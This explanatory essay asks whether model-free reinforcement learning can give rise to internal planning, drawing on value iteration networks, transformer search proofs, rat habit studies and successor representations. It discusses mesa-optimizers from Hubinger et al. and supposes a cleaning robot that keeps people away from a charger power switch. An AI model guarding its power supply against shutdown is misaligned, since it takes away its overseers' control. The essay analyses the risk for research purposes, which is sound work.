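# Can model-free reinforcement learning produce planning, and does the argument for instrumental goals depend on it?

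## Model-free learning, planning and instrumental goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. There are two broad families of methods. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent plans using a model of its environment that predicts what will follow from an action. In model-free reinforcement learning, the designers supply neither a model nor a planning procedure. Training makes an action more likely when reward has followed it and less likely when it hasn't.

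The distinction matters to a debate about the risks of advanced AI. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that capable systems will tend to seek resources, influence and their own continued operation whatever their ultimate goals, because these things help with almost any goal. The agent in this argument plans, in that it works out what would help it and then pursues it. But many systems come from model-free training and have no built-in planner. Whether the argument applies to them depends on whether such training can produce planning on its own, in a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). It also depends on how much of the argument still holds if training produces something simpler.

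### Learning from reward

A hypothetical cleaning robot moves around a three-by-three grid. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and its charger is in the top-right. A pillar fills the centre square, and a wall separates the charger from the square directly below it. The robot loses one point for every move and gains ten for reaching the charger.

The *state* is the agent's situation, here the square the robot occupies. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *reward* is the number the robot receives after each move. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the policy the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards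 under a given policy.

Going up the left side and then along the top takes four moves, so under the best policy the starting square has a value of 10 − 4 = 6. The square just below the charger has a value of only 3, the lowest on the board, because the wall makes the trip to the charger seven moves long. The square's value shows that it is a bad place to be, but the reward for moving into it does not, because most other moves also lose one point.

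In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, written θ. Policy-gradient methods adjust those weights directly. The classical one, REINFORCE, lets the agent finish an episode and then applies this update for each action it took:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy gave to action *a* in state *s*, and the term with ∇ is the direction to shift the weights to make that action more likely. *G* is the return, the sum of the rewards that came after the action, and α is a small step size. A larger return therefore changes the weights more in favour of repeating the action. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from *G*, typically an estimate of the state's value, so that only better-than-expected results strengthen an action.

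Suppose the untrained robot goes up or right from its starting square with equal probability. If it goes up and on to the charger, its return is 6. If it goes right, it hits the wall after three moves, walks back and takes the other route, for a total of ten moves and a return of 0. Let the baseline be 3 and the step size 0.1. The policy has one adjustable number per action, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts these numbers into probabilities. A single episode of either kind then raises the probability of going up first from 50 to about 57 per cent, because a return three points below the baseline makes "right" less likely by as much as a return three points above it makes "up" more likely. After enough episodes the robot goes up nearly every time.

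This update has no term for the wall or for what lies beyond the next square. It adjusts the weights according to the return the agent received. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used an update of this form in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, with the network's own value estimate as the baseline. They trained the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that runs several internal passes before each action.

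### Two meanings of "model-free"

The term "model-free" can describe how an agent learns: from reward, with no model of the environment to plan with. It can also describe what the trained agent computes when it acts, namely a direct response to the situation with no prediction of consequences. It is easy to slide from the first meaning to the second. Sutton and Barto themselves describe model-free methods as trial-and-error learning, "viewed as almost the opposite of planning". Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, make the step explicitly. Once training ends, they write, the policy stays fixed and the agent merely looks up an action, without reflection. They compare this to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. (Their own conclusion is that such an agent can still act with intent, because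 purposeful behaviour need not involve planning.)

"Looking up" is a fair description of an agent that stores its policy as a table, but applying it to a large network assumes without argument that the network doesn't plan. A policy can be a fixed function from situations to actions and still require a lot of computation to choose each action. A chess program that searches through thousands of continuations may give the same move every time it meets the same position, but it is still searching. Sutton and Barto's definition of a policy allows for this, since it includes both simple tables and policies that involve extensive computation such as a search.

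In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) argue against treating policies as static functions. They represent a policy as a program with a limited running time and prove that on some tasks, policies with more time do arbitrarily better than policies with less. Their intuition is that a policy needs a certain amount of computation to represent the correct algorithm for a problem, and will learn heuristics if it has less. The proof constructs tasks specifically to show that they exist, so it doesn't establish how common such tasks are. Still, the paper treats the computation a policy performs as separate from the training signal, which seems to me the right distinction.

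Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, point out that a "thinking" step earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world, which makes it puzzling that reward would ever favour thinking. In their theoretical model, choosing to think amounts to improving the policy by one step before acting again, and whether training leads to this depends on the initial policy. Model-free training therefore neither rules out planning nor guarantees it, so finding out whether a particular network plans requires examining that network.

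### What counts as planning

An agent can plan before it faces a choice or at the time of choice. In what Sutton and Barto call background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve its policy or value estimates in advance. The robot might spend the night simulating trips on a map of the board and adjusting its policy, then follow that policy in the morning. Decision-time planning begins when the agent meets a new state and ends when it chooses an action. The robot stands in its corner, traces both routes and then moves. The two kinds can blend, but the question about model-free agents concerns decision-time planning, and "planning" refers to that kind from here on.

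On the strict definition, an agent plans only if it uses an explicit world model to pick the action with the best predicted long-term consequences. A *world model* is any representation, built in or learned, that predicts what follows from actions. Someone who crosses a dark bedroom without hitting the furniture relies on one. The standard example of a strict planner is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that learns a model of its environment and runs a tree search on it, comparing many possible sequences of moves. A model-free agent therefore can't plan, more or less by definition.

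Guez and colleagues found that definition unsatisfying because it would exclude a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planning process almost perfectly. They chose to judge planning by its effects on behaviour. The drawback is that two systems can behave identically when only one of them looks ahead. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which two tic-tac-toe players play exactly the same games, but one works out the best move from the rules and the other reads it from a giant table.

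Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offer a looser definition that still concerns what goes on inside. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they set three conditions:

1. The agent forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

The agent can make its predictions in any way, so its model can take any form and be anywhere in the network. The robot meets the conditions if it represents both "up, up, right, right" and "right, right, up, up", predicts that the second will end at the wall, and goes up for that reason. It fails the second condition if it represents only the route it is going to take, without assessing it. It fails the third if it computes a route that has no effect on its movements.

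The second condition needs some care because a value estimate is also a prediction. A robot that stores the number 6 for its starting square has, in a sense, predicted the consequences of following its policy. But the number only estimates how much reward the robot will get. It doesn't represent the wall or the order of the squares, and the robot can't use it to compare two routes it has never tried. Comparing courses of action requires some representation of what each would lead to, which stored values don't provide.

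A *learned heuristic*, by contrast, is a rule from situation to action that training has reinforced and that the agent follows without predicting consequences. A commuter who turns left at the bakery every morning has one, and may turn left on a Saturday too, when the errand is in the other direction. For the robot, the rule "In the left column, go up; in the top row, go right" would be enough. On this one board, an observer could not tell a robot that follows this rule from a robot that plans.

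In practice, planning and heuristics blend into each other. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, learned to judge how promising positions were by playing against itself. It then searched a few steps ahead and used those judgements to rate the positions where the search stopped. Sutton and Barto report that deeper search improved its moves but made them slower. Its play relied on both search and learned judgement, much as a human chess master calculates some lines and judges others by feel. One participant in the forum discussion argues that habitual and goal-directed thinking lie on a smooth spectrum.

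A single system can also plan on some tasks and not others. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of one family of language models, found no single planning mechanism that a model used for every task. Larger models planned more, and they learned to plan on common tasks sooner than on rarer ones, so their abilities were piecemeal. A yes-or-no answer about whether a network plans may therefore leave out most of what matters: on which tasks it plans, how far ahead, and how well the ability carries over to situations unlike those in training.

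### Instrumental goals and instrumental convergence

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. A woman might renew her passport only so that she can visit her sister abroad. In this example, the visit is her final goal and renewing the passport is an instrumental goal.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. Money is an everyday example, since people who want to travel, paint or feed the hungry can all use more of it. For AI, the usual candidates are resources, influence and survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the thesis in 2012. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals from the further claim that a wide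 range of intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a formal definition based on what an agent would choose. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with randomly generated preferences, always choosing what it expects to satisfy them best, is at least as likely to choose the option that ranks higher on that goal as the one that ranks lower.

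A trained network may or may not resemble such an agent, and the cleaning robot shows why the difference could matter. It might return to its charger because training rewarded it for docking whenever the battery ran low, or because it predicts that a flat battery would leave the floor dirty. On an ordinary day, the robot would behave the same way in either case. But if somebody installed a switch that cuts power to the charger, something the robot never met in training, a robot that predicts consequences would have a reason to keep people away from the switch, provided it understood what the switch does and cared only about clean floors. A robot with only the docking habit would have no such reason and would go on docking as before.

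## How network weights could hold a planner

A network with fixed weights can carry out a planning algorithm by applying the same calculation to each new problem, much as a chess program with fixed code can search. The clearest demonstration uses value iteration, a classic algorithm.

### Planning as a repeated calculation

Value iteration starts by giving every state a value of 0. It then goes over all the states again and again, and on each pass it applies this update:

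Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′) ]

Here Vₙ(s) is the value of state *s* after *n* passes, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* there, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. The discount γ is a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. For each action, a pass adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the states the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and then keeps the highest total. With enough passes, the values settle on those of the best policy. The calculation needs R and P, which together are a model of the environment.

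As an example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor with a goal at one end. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| | 1 step from goal | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
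| After pass 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

On the first pass, only the cell beside the goal gains a value, because it is the only cell from which a single move earns the reward. Each later pass gives a value to one more cell, so the second cell gains 0.9 × 1 and the third gains 0.9 × 0.9. After three passes, the fourth cell still has a value of 0. Both directions from it score 0, so an agent there has no reason to choose one over the other.

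On a grid, an ordinary image-processing network can perform each of these passes using convolution. A small set of weights, called a filter, slides across an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels around each point. If the "image" is a map of values, a filter with 0.9 on the right-hand neighbour and 0 everywhere else computes the discounted value of moving right for every cell at once. Three more filters cover the other directions. The network completes one pass by adding the rewards and taking the maximum of the four results. It can then feed the new values back through the same layer for the next pass. Using the same filters everywhere assumes that a move has the same effect everywhere on the grid, a property that *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) describes as translation invariance.

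*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a network built around this loop. Its first layers turn a picture of the map into a reward for each cell. The loop then runs a fixed number of times, and the last layers convert the scores for the agent's current cell into a choice of move. Walls should be a problem, since a move into a wall doesn't have the usual effect. The network avoided this by learning rewards that were strongly negative at obstacles, positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so that the values led around the obstacles.

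A network like this needs no separate stage for learning a model, because gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that improve performance, can tune the rewards, the filters and the final layers together. Tamar and colleagues point out that a model-free method can therefore train the whole network. They did this on small grids, although most of their experiments trained the network to imitate expert moves. The network computes new values for each map, including maps it wasn't trained on, whereas the cleaning robot might store the single number 6 for its starting square. An agent that always moves towards the higher value will follow a route, even though the network doesn't list one.

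However, the designers supplied the loop. They wired the network for value iteration and left the rewards and the effects of moves to be learned in training, so the planner did not arise on its own. Tamar and colleagues also considered whether a plain deep network could learn the same computation. In principle it could, given enough layers, but it would have many more weights to learn. Reusing one set of weights for every pass made the solution easier to learn but was not essential. When they gave each pass its own weights, success on new maps fell from 98 to 92 per cent with a fifth of the training data and from 99 to 96 per cent with all of it.

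### How far ahead a network can look

Because each pass carries information only one cell further, the number of passes limits how far ahead the network can plan. Tamar and colleagues set the number in proportion to the grid's size, using 10 passes on an 8 × 8 map and 20 on a 16 × 16 one, for example. A winding maze needs far more. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that a 100 × 100 maze typically takes thousands of planning steps, and that the original design performs poorly on it. They attribute this to having too few passes and an overly simple learned model. Their redesigned network extends to 5,000 layers and solves such mazes.

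Grids and convolution aren't essential. *One for All* (2026) shows how to construct a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that performs a step of value estimation in each layer. Its weights are fixed, and the input supplies the details of the environment. This is only part of planning, because the network estimates how good states are but doesn't choose actions.

Other algorithms also look further ahead per layer than value iteration does. If one layer works out which places lie within two steps of each other, the next can join pairs of two-step routes into four-step routes, and the horizon doubles with each further layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a result of this kind for depth-first search, which follows one branch of a network of paths until it hits a dead end, then backs up and tries another. For any *k*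 of at least 3, a transformer with *k* layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead when choosing a branch, which is 33 steps for eight layers and 513 for twelve.

But this transformer's input lists all the paths, and its width, the amount of information it holds at each point in the input, grows with the number of places on the map. Chess and Go have too many positions to list. A network playing them would have to generate the relevant positions itself, and it could run out of room to hold them before it ran out of layers.

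### Why training might favour search

Training might never find weights like these in a network where nobody has built the loop. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that it sometimes will. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that does its own searching, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimizer*.

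Their main argument concerns variety. Training can prepare a good response to every situation in advance, or it can build a search routine that finds a response on the spot. Prepared responses have to cover every situation that might arise, whereas search has to deal only with the one that does. Hubinger and colleagues put this into a toy model, in which training settles on the value of *x* that makes this sum as large as possible:

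(P − f(x)) / N + x

*P* is the total effort that goes into training. *N* is the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The trained network contributes *x* by searching whenever it faces a situation, and building a search routine of that strength uses up f(x) of the training effort. What remains has to be shared out among all *N* situations. (The units are bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration.)

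Suppose, using invented numbers, that *P* is 1,000 and that a search routine takes up 400 of it and adds 10 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, prepared responses alone provide 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits for each, while the network with search gets only 600 / 10 + 10 = 70, so search isn't worth building. With 100 situations, prepared responses alone provide 10 bits each, and the network with search gets 6 + 10 = 16. The break-even point is 40 situations, and the advantage of search keeps growing beyond it.

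Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on questionable simplifications. The most doubtful is the assumption that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. A chess rule such as "keep your king safe" is useful in an enormous number of positions, so the number of situations that must be learned separately may be much smaller than the number of positions. Variety in situations favours search only if general rules of thumb handle that variety badly.

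The second argument concerns compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, while a method for solving any maze is fairly short. A network with limited capacity, or a training process that favours simple solutions, might therefore end up with the method. A very large network may have enough room to manage without it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network could learn the method even if training involved only one maze. But they also expect larger networks, and networks with memory, to be more likely to contain search, because such networks can represent more algorithms and have more time to run them. A very small network may have no room for a search routine.

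Many of the reasons to doubt that training would produce a planner come from the same paper. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so search would gain nothing there. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which makes it efficient to do the work during training, and any penalty on running time also favors this. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, and half a search routine may be no better than none, so a good planner could exist among the possible weights with no path of steady improvement leading to it.

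Hubinger and colleagues cite programs for chess, Go and shogi as evidence that heuristics alone don't scale, since the best of them in 2019 used tree search. The forum post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* points out that gradient descent did not discover the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for these games. Engineers programmed it in. Even so, according to the post, a recurrent network could in principle emulate any algorithm, including tree search. The example is good evidence that search was useful in these games, but it provides none that training would have produced it.

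### AlphaGo without its tree search

Joe Carlsmith and a reviewer discussed this case in late 2021 under a forum post, Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had asked several people to review Carlsmith's draft report on that question. In a response to one of them, Carlsmith wrote that a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once and in one direction, could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip. The reviewer, whom Carlsmith calls only "Ben", disagreed. This is probably Ben Garfinkel, since the other Ben on the list of reviewers joined in 2023.

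Garfinkel compared two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The full version uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game, concentrating on the promising ones. Garfinkel considered this planning because the program simulates the results of different moves and uses them to choose. In the version without tree search, the network takes in the board and outputs a move, and Garfinkel saw no sense in which it does the same thing. With enough training it might still play as well as a person, but by a different kind of thinking.

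Another participant, apparently the reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed that AlphaGo's network probably runs no detailed simulations, though it could in principle. Kokotajlo expected that a network would eventually run them if its size and training time kept increasing, because the simplest circuit that scored highly would be one that simulated. This prediction relies on the same compression argument.

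Garfinkel replied with two doubts. First, someone who plans can improve a decision without learning anything new. A chess player can keep looking at a tempting move and find a better one, but AlphaGo's network has no setting that makes it spend longer on a move. Second, planning tends to take many steps in sequence, and eight layers seemed far too few. Garfinkel couldn't rule out that, on a looser notion of planning, a single run through a network does something equivalent to tree search. But that might take "a really huge number of layers", and Garfinkel was not sure that adding layers would make a network start to plan.

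Another commenter thought this overstated what was necessary, arguing that most of the benefit of search comes from the first few positions examined and that a network can repeat its layers, as value iteration networks do. Kokotajlo still seems to have granted that eight layers were too few for serious thought. People spend seconds or minutes on problems that require it, at something like 100 sequential steps per second, so a minute's thought would be about 6,000 steps.

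Ma and Sojoudi's later result suggests that the number of layers is a weaker objection than it was thought to be, because eight layers can be enough for 33 steps of look-ahead. The result applies when the network can read the whole map, and Go has no such map. Repeating layers also makes it possible to adjust the number of planning steps without changing the weights. In the corridor example, running the calculation for four passes instead of three gives the fourth cell its value, so an agent there can choose the right direction.

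Carlsmith concluded that the disagreement was partly about the word "planning", and distinguished two kinds:

- In the first, something like a simulation takes place and helps, in the right way, to determine what the system does.
- In the second, the simulation also leaves the system with a better policy afterwards.

Carlsmith suggested telling the two kinds apart by giving a system the same problem twice. If it can do better on the second attempt because of simulations it ran during the first, it is capable of the second kind. People usually do both when they plan. Carlsmith thought that feedforward networks could do the first kind in principle, though shallow ones would struggle to do much of it in practice. The second kind seemed more worrying because it lets a system change its behaviour without new data. But Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking relied mainly on the first kind, which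 is also the one at issue for model-free agents.

The distinction doesn't quite capture Garfinkel's objection. AlphaGo with tree search is Garfinkel's own example of a planner, yet it could easily fail the repeated-problem test. Its weights stay the same from game to game, so if it discards its calculations after each move, it will do no better when the same position comes up again. Garfinkel stressed that more thinking about a single move makes that move better. Carlsmith treats this as a separate property, which either kind of planner might have or lack. A value iteration network simulates before it acts, learns nothing lasting from the simulation, and can benefit from extra passes.

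The commenter who played down the need for layers relied on *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. The largest networks had eight layers. Jones used AlphaZero's method, in which the network plays against itself with a tree search that improves its choice of moves, then learns from those games. Jones then varied the size of the search during play on the largest board.

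Training and search could be exchanged at a steady rate. With each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play just as well using about a fifteenth of the compute at play time, down to a search that examines a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected improving play through search to take much less computation than improving it through training. Jones suggested that the two differ because search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues' model rests on the same reasoning, but in Hex this preparation was practical, presumably because positions have a lot in common.

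Jones measured how well the agents played but did not examine their internal workings. A network that no longer needs tree search may have learned to search internally, or it may only have become better at evaluating positions. Every network learned from games played with tree search, so the experiment shows how much a network can learn from the results of a planner supplied by its designers.

### Shortcuts despite enough capacity

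In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) checked whether a network had learned the proper method for a simpler problem, finding which points in a diagram of dots and lines have a path between them. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this whenever the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L steps, or nine steps for two layers. They then trained standard two-layer transformers on random diagrams of 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new random diagrams, but they almost never gave a fully correct answer on diagrams made of two separate chains of ten points.

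No path in those chains is longer than nine steps, so a lack of layers did not cause the difficulty. Ye and colleagues' analysis suggests a shortcut did, which was to predict that two points are connected if both have many lines attached. This is usually right in random diagrams. The examples determined whether training strengthened the shortcut or the exact, general method. Diagrams with paths too long for the network favoured the shortcut, because the exact method couldn't give the right answer on them. When Ye and colleagues left those diagrams out, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact method. This complicates the argument from variety, since adding harder cases made the networks less likely to learn the general method.

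Making a transformer larger does not always help it learn to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), transformers did learn to search when given suitable training examples. The representation of each point in the graph stored the set of points reachable from it, and the network merged these sets layer by layer. But transformers of all sizes had trouble with larger graphs, even when they could write out intermediate steps. This counts against the expectation that bigger networks and longer training will be enough, at least for this architecture and this way of training. But Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search by gradient descent and apply it to graphs it has never seen, although their training examples were carefully chosen records of the search itself.

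In all three studies, the networks learned from correct answers or worked examples. A model-free agent gets only reward, which doesn't show it what a search looks like, so it may well find it harder to learn to plan. A proof that some setting of the weights would plan also doesn't show which setting training has reached. Ye and colleagues' networks had the capacity for the right algorithm and did almost perfectly on familiar problems, but a test with two plain chains of dots showed that they were using a shortcut.

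## Why planning adapts to change better than learned habits

Psychologists were trying to distinguish planning from habit in rats long before anyone trained a neural network. A rat that runs straight to the food may expect to find food there, or it may only be repeating movements that led to food before. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as nothing changes, so experimenters change something, such as the route or the value of the food, and watch whether the rat's behaviour changes with it.

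### Mazes and levers

In 1930 the American psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. Until then the third group made far more wrong turns than the fed rats, but within a couple of days of finding food they made about as few. They had evidently learned the layout without a reward, except perhaps the relief of leaving the maze. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. A method that only strengthens rewarded actions would have had almost nothing to learn from during the first ten days.

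Tolman and Honzik also tested detours. Their rats knew a short, a medium and a long path to the food, and preferred them in that order. The short and medium paths shared a final stretch. When a barrier closed the short path near its start, the rats usually took the medium one. When it closed the shared stretch, most of them backed out and went straight to the long path. If they had followed their past preference, they would have tried the medium path first.

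Tolman later wrote about such results in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", which many readers take as an early claim that animals have internal representations of the world. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading imports ideas from later psychology and badly distorts the text. How we read Tolman doesn't change how the rats behaved, but their behaviour doesn't establish what they computed.

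Devaluation experiments change how much the animal wants the reward, but not the route to it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the other food. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then inject it with something that makes it ill. In the final test, pressing the lever produced nothing. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

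The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't discover then that pressing it now led to something disgusting. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad.

Longer training can remove the effect. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams was the first to find that rats with extensive training keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and many later experiments repeated the result. Psychologists call this a *habit*, a response that the situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. A habit is similar to a learned heuristic in a network.

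The evidence from rats is less tidy than that summary. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training and found that only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, made food less attractive by letting hungry rats eat their fill. Highly trained rats kept pressing even after they had tried the pellets when they weren't hungry. This persistence came from having eaten so many pellets while hungry, and had little to do with how much they had practiced pressing the lever. The rats pressed less once they had more chances to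 eat the pellets when full. Some apparent habits may therefore reflect a value the rats learned for the food while hungry and have not yet updated.

Experiments have mostly failed to show that longer training makes people act more out of habit. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, but three later studies failed to reproduce the best-known human result. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried again with 107 students, using money instead of food so that a key press that had earned money would now lose it. Three days of training produced no more habit than one. The people who kept pressing tended to be those for whom this devaluation had worked badly, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test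 fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three more experiments that found no habit when they changed whether pressing helped or hurt.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants gave the habitual response when they had to answer fast, but the same participants adjusted to the new situation when they had longer to prepare. So people seem to keep their ability to plan after practice. Practice adds a faster response, which they give when they don't have time to plan.

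### How long a stored value takes to change

A little arithmetic shows why a system that relies on stored values should be slow to adapt. Suppose an agent chooses between two cafés. It has stored a value of 10 for the first and 5 for the second, and always goes to the one with the higher value. After each visit it applies a standard model-free update:

Q ← Q + α · (r − Q)

*Q* is the stored value, *r* is the reward it just received, and α is the learning rate, here 0.1. The first café then changes hands and its reward falls to 0. Each visit now removes a tenth of the stored value:

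| Visits since the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 5.90 | 5.31 | 4.78 |

The agent needs seven bad visits before it tries the other café. A planner that hears about the new owner predicts a reward of 0, compares it with the other café's 5, and switches before making a bad visit.

A higher learning rate would shorten the delay. At 0.5, two visits would be enough. But the agent would then also abandon a good café after a couple of unlucky meals, so a lower rate works better when rewards are noisy. And if the second café improves from 5 to 20 while the first stays at 10, the agent never goes there, so it can't learn of the change unless it sometimes tries the second café at random.

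The estimate of seven visits is also optimistic, because it applies only if the agent is still learning. Engineers often stop adjusting a network's weights once training ends. A network that stored these values in its weights would then go to the bad café forever, unless its activations could track what happened on recent visits.

### Storing predictions instead of values

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, described an approach that falls between stored values and planning. The agent stores a prediction of where it will go and keeps this separate from how good each place is:

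V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

R(s′) is the reward in state *s′*. M(s, s′) is the *successor representation*: the number of times the agent can expect to visit *s′* after starting in *s*, with later visits discounted. In symbols,

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

where E means the expected value, the sum runs over time steps *t*, and 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in *s′* at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The agent can learn *M* from experience much as a model-free agent learns values. It compares what it predicted from one state with what it predicts from the next, and corrects the difference. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, choices that look like the work of a planner can therefore come from the machinery of model-free learning.

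Suppose a mouse stands between two doors. The left door leads through a red room to a box with 10 pellets, and the right door leads through a blue room to a box with 5. The mouse has stored that going left leads to one visit to the left box and none to the right box, so, ignoring discounting, it values the left door at 1 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 10. Someone then puts the mouse directly in the red room, and it walks to the left box and finds it empty. Back at the doors, it computes 1 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0 for the left door and 5 for the right, so it goes right. A mouse that had stored only the value of each door would still value the left door at 10, because it hasn't gone through that door since the box was emptied.

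Now suppose both boxes are full again but the rooms have swapped exits, so that the red room leads to the 5 pellets and the blue room to the 10. The mouse explores each room and learns this. But it still predicts that the left door leads to the box with 10 pellets, and only walking through that door again would correct the prediction. So it goes left and gets 5. A planner would work out that the right door leads to the blue room, which now leads to the 10 pellets, and would go right.

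| What changes | Stored values | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the boxes | Adapts slowly | Adapts at once | Adapts at once |
| Where the rooms lead | Adapts slowly | Adapts slowly | Adapts at once |

"At once" means as soon as the agent learns of the change, wherever that happens. The successor representation also depends on the agent's old policy. If a large reward appears in a place the agent used to avoid, the old predictions include few visits there, so the agent will undervalue the routes that lead to it.

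Two experiments with people, published in 2017, used this difference. In the first, 58 participants each played 20 short games. They watched sequences of three images that ended in a reward and learned which opening image led to more reward. They then saw the sequences from the middle image onwards, sometimes with the rewards swapped and sometimes with the connections between images swapped, and said which opening image they now preferred. Either swap should have reversed their preference. Preferences shifted more when the rewards were swapped than when the connections were, but they shifted clearly in both cases and hardly at all in control games where nothing had changed.

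In the second experiment, 88 people steered a figure through the rooms of a castle. The odds that someone changed their first move were about 2.2 times as high after a change in rewards as after a change in the available moves. The odds after a change in the available moves were still about ten times those in the control condition.

Pure planning predicts that people will adapt equally well to both kinds of change, while a pure successor representation predicts that they won't adapt when the connections change. A mixture of the two fitted the results best. Participants in the first experiment took longest to answer after the connections had changed, which is consistent with their doing extra calculation when their stored predictions had become wrong.

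Successor representations weaken some of the classic evidence for planning, because they would produce the same behaviour as a planner in latent learning, devaluation and the two-step task, a common laboratory test of planning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way. Adams and Dickinson's rats may have known that the lever led to a certain food without simulating anything when they faced the lever. Tolman and Honzik's detours are harder to explain without planning because the route itself changed.

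A successor representation also predicts what follows from the agent's behaviour, so it is a world model in the broad sense. But it adds up future visits to each state without recording their order, and the agent doesn't use it to build and compare new routes. A network can therefore contain a world model without planning.

### What planning costs

With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves. A planner can ignore most of them, but it still has to do some work for every decision, while using a stored value takes one look-up. Kool et al. (2018) say that flexibility unavoidably requires this extra time and computation.

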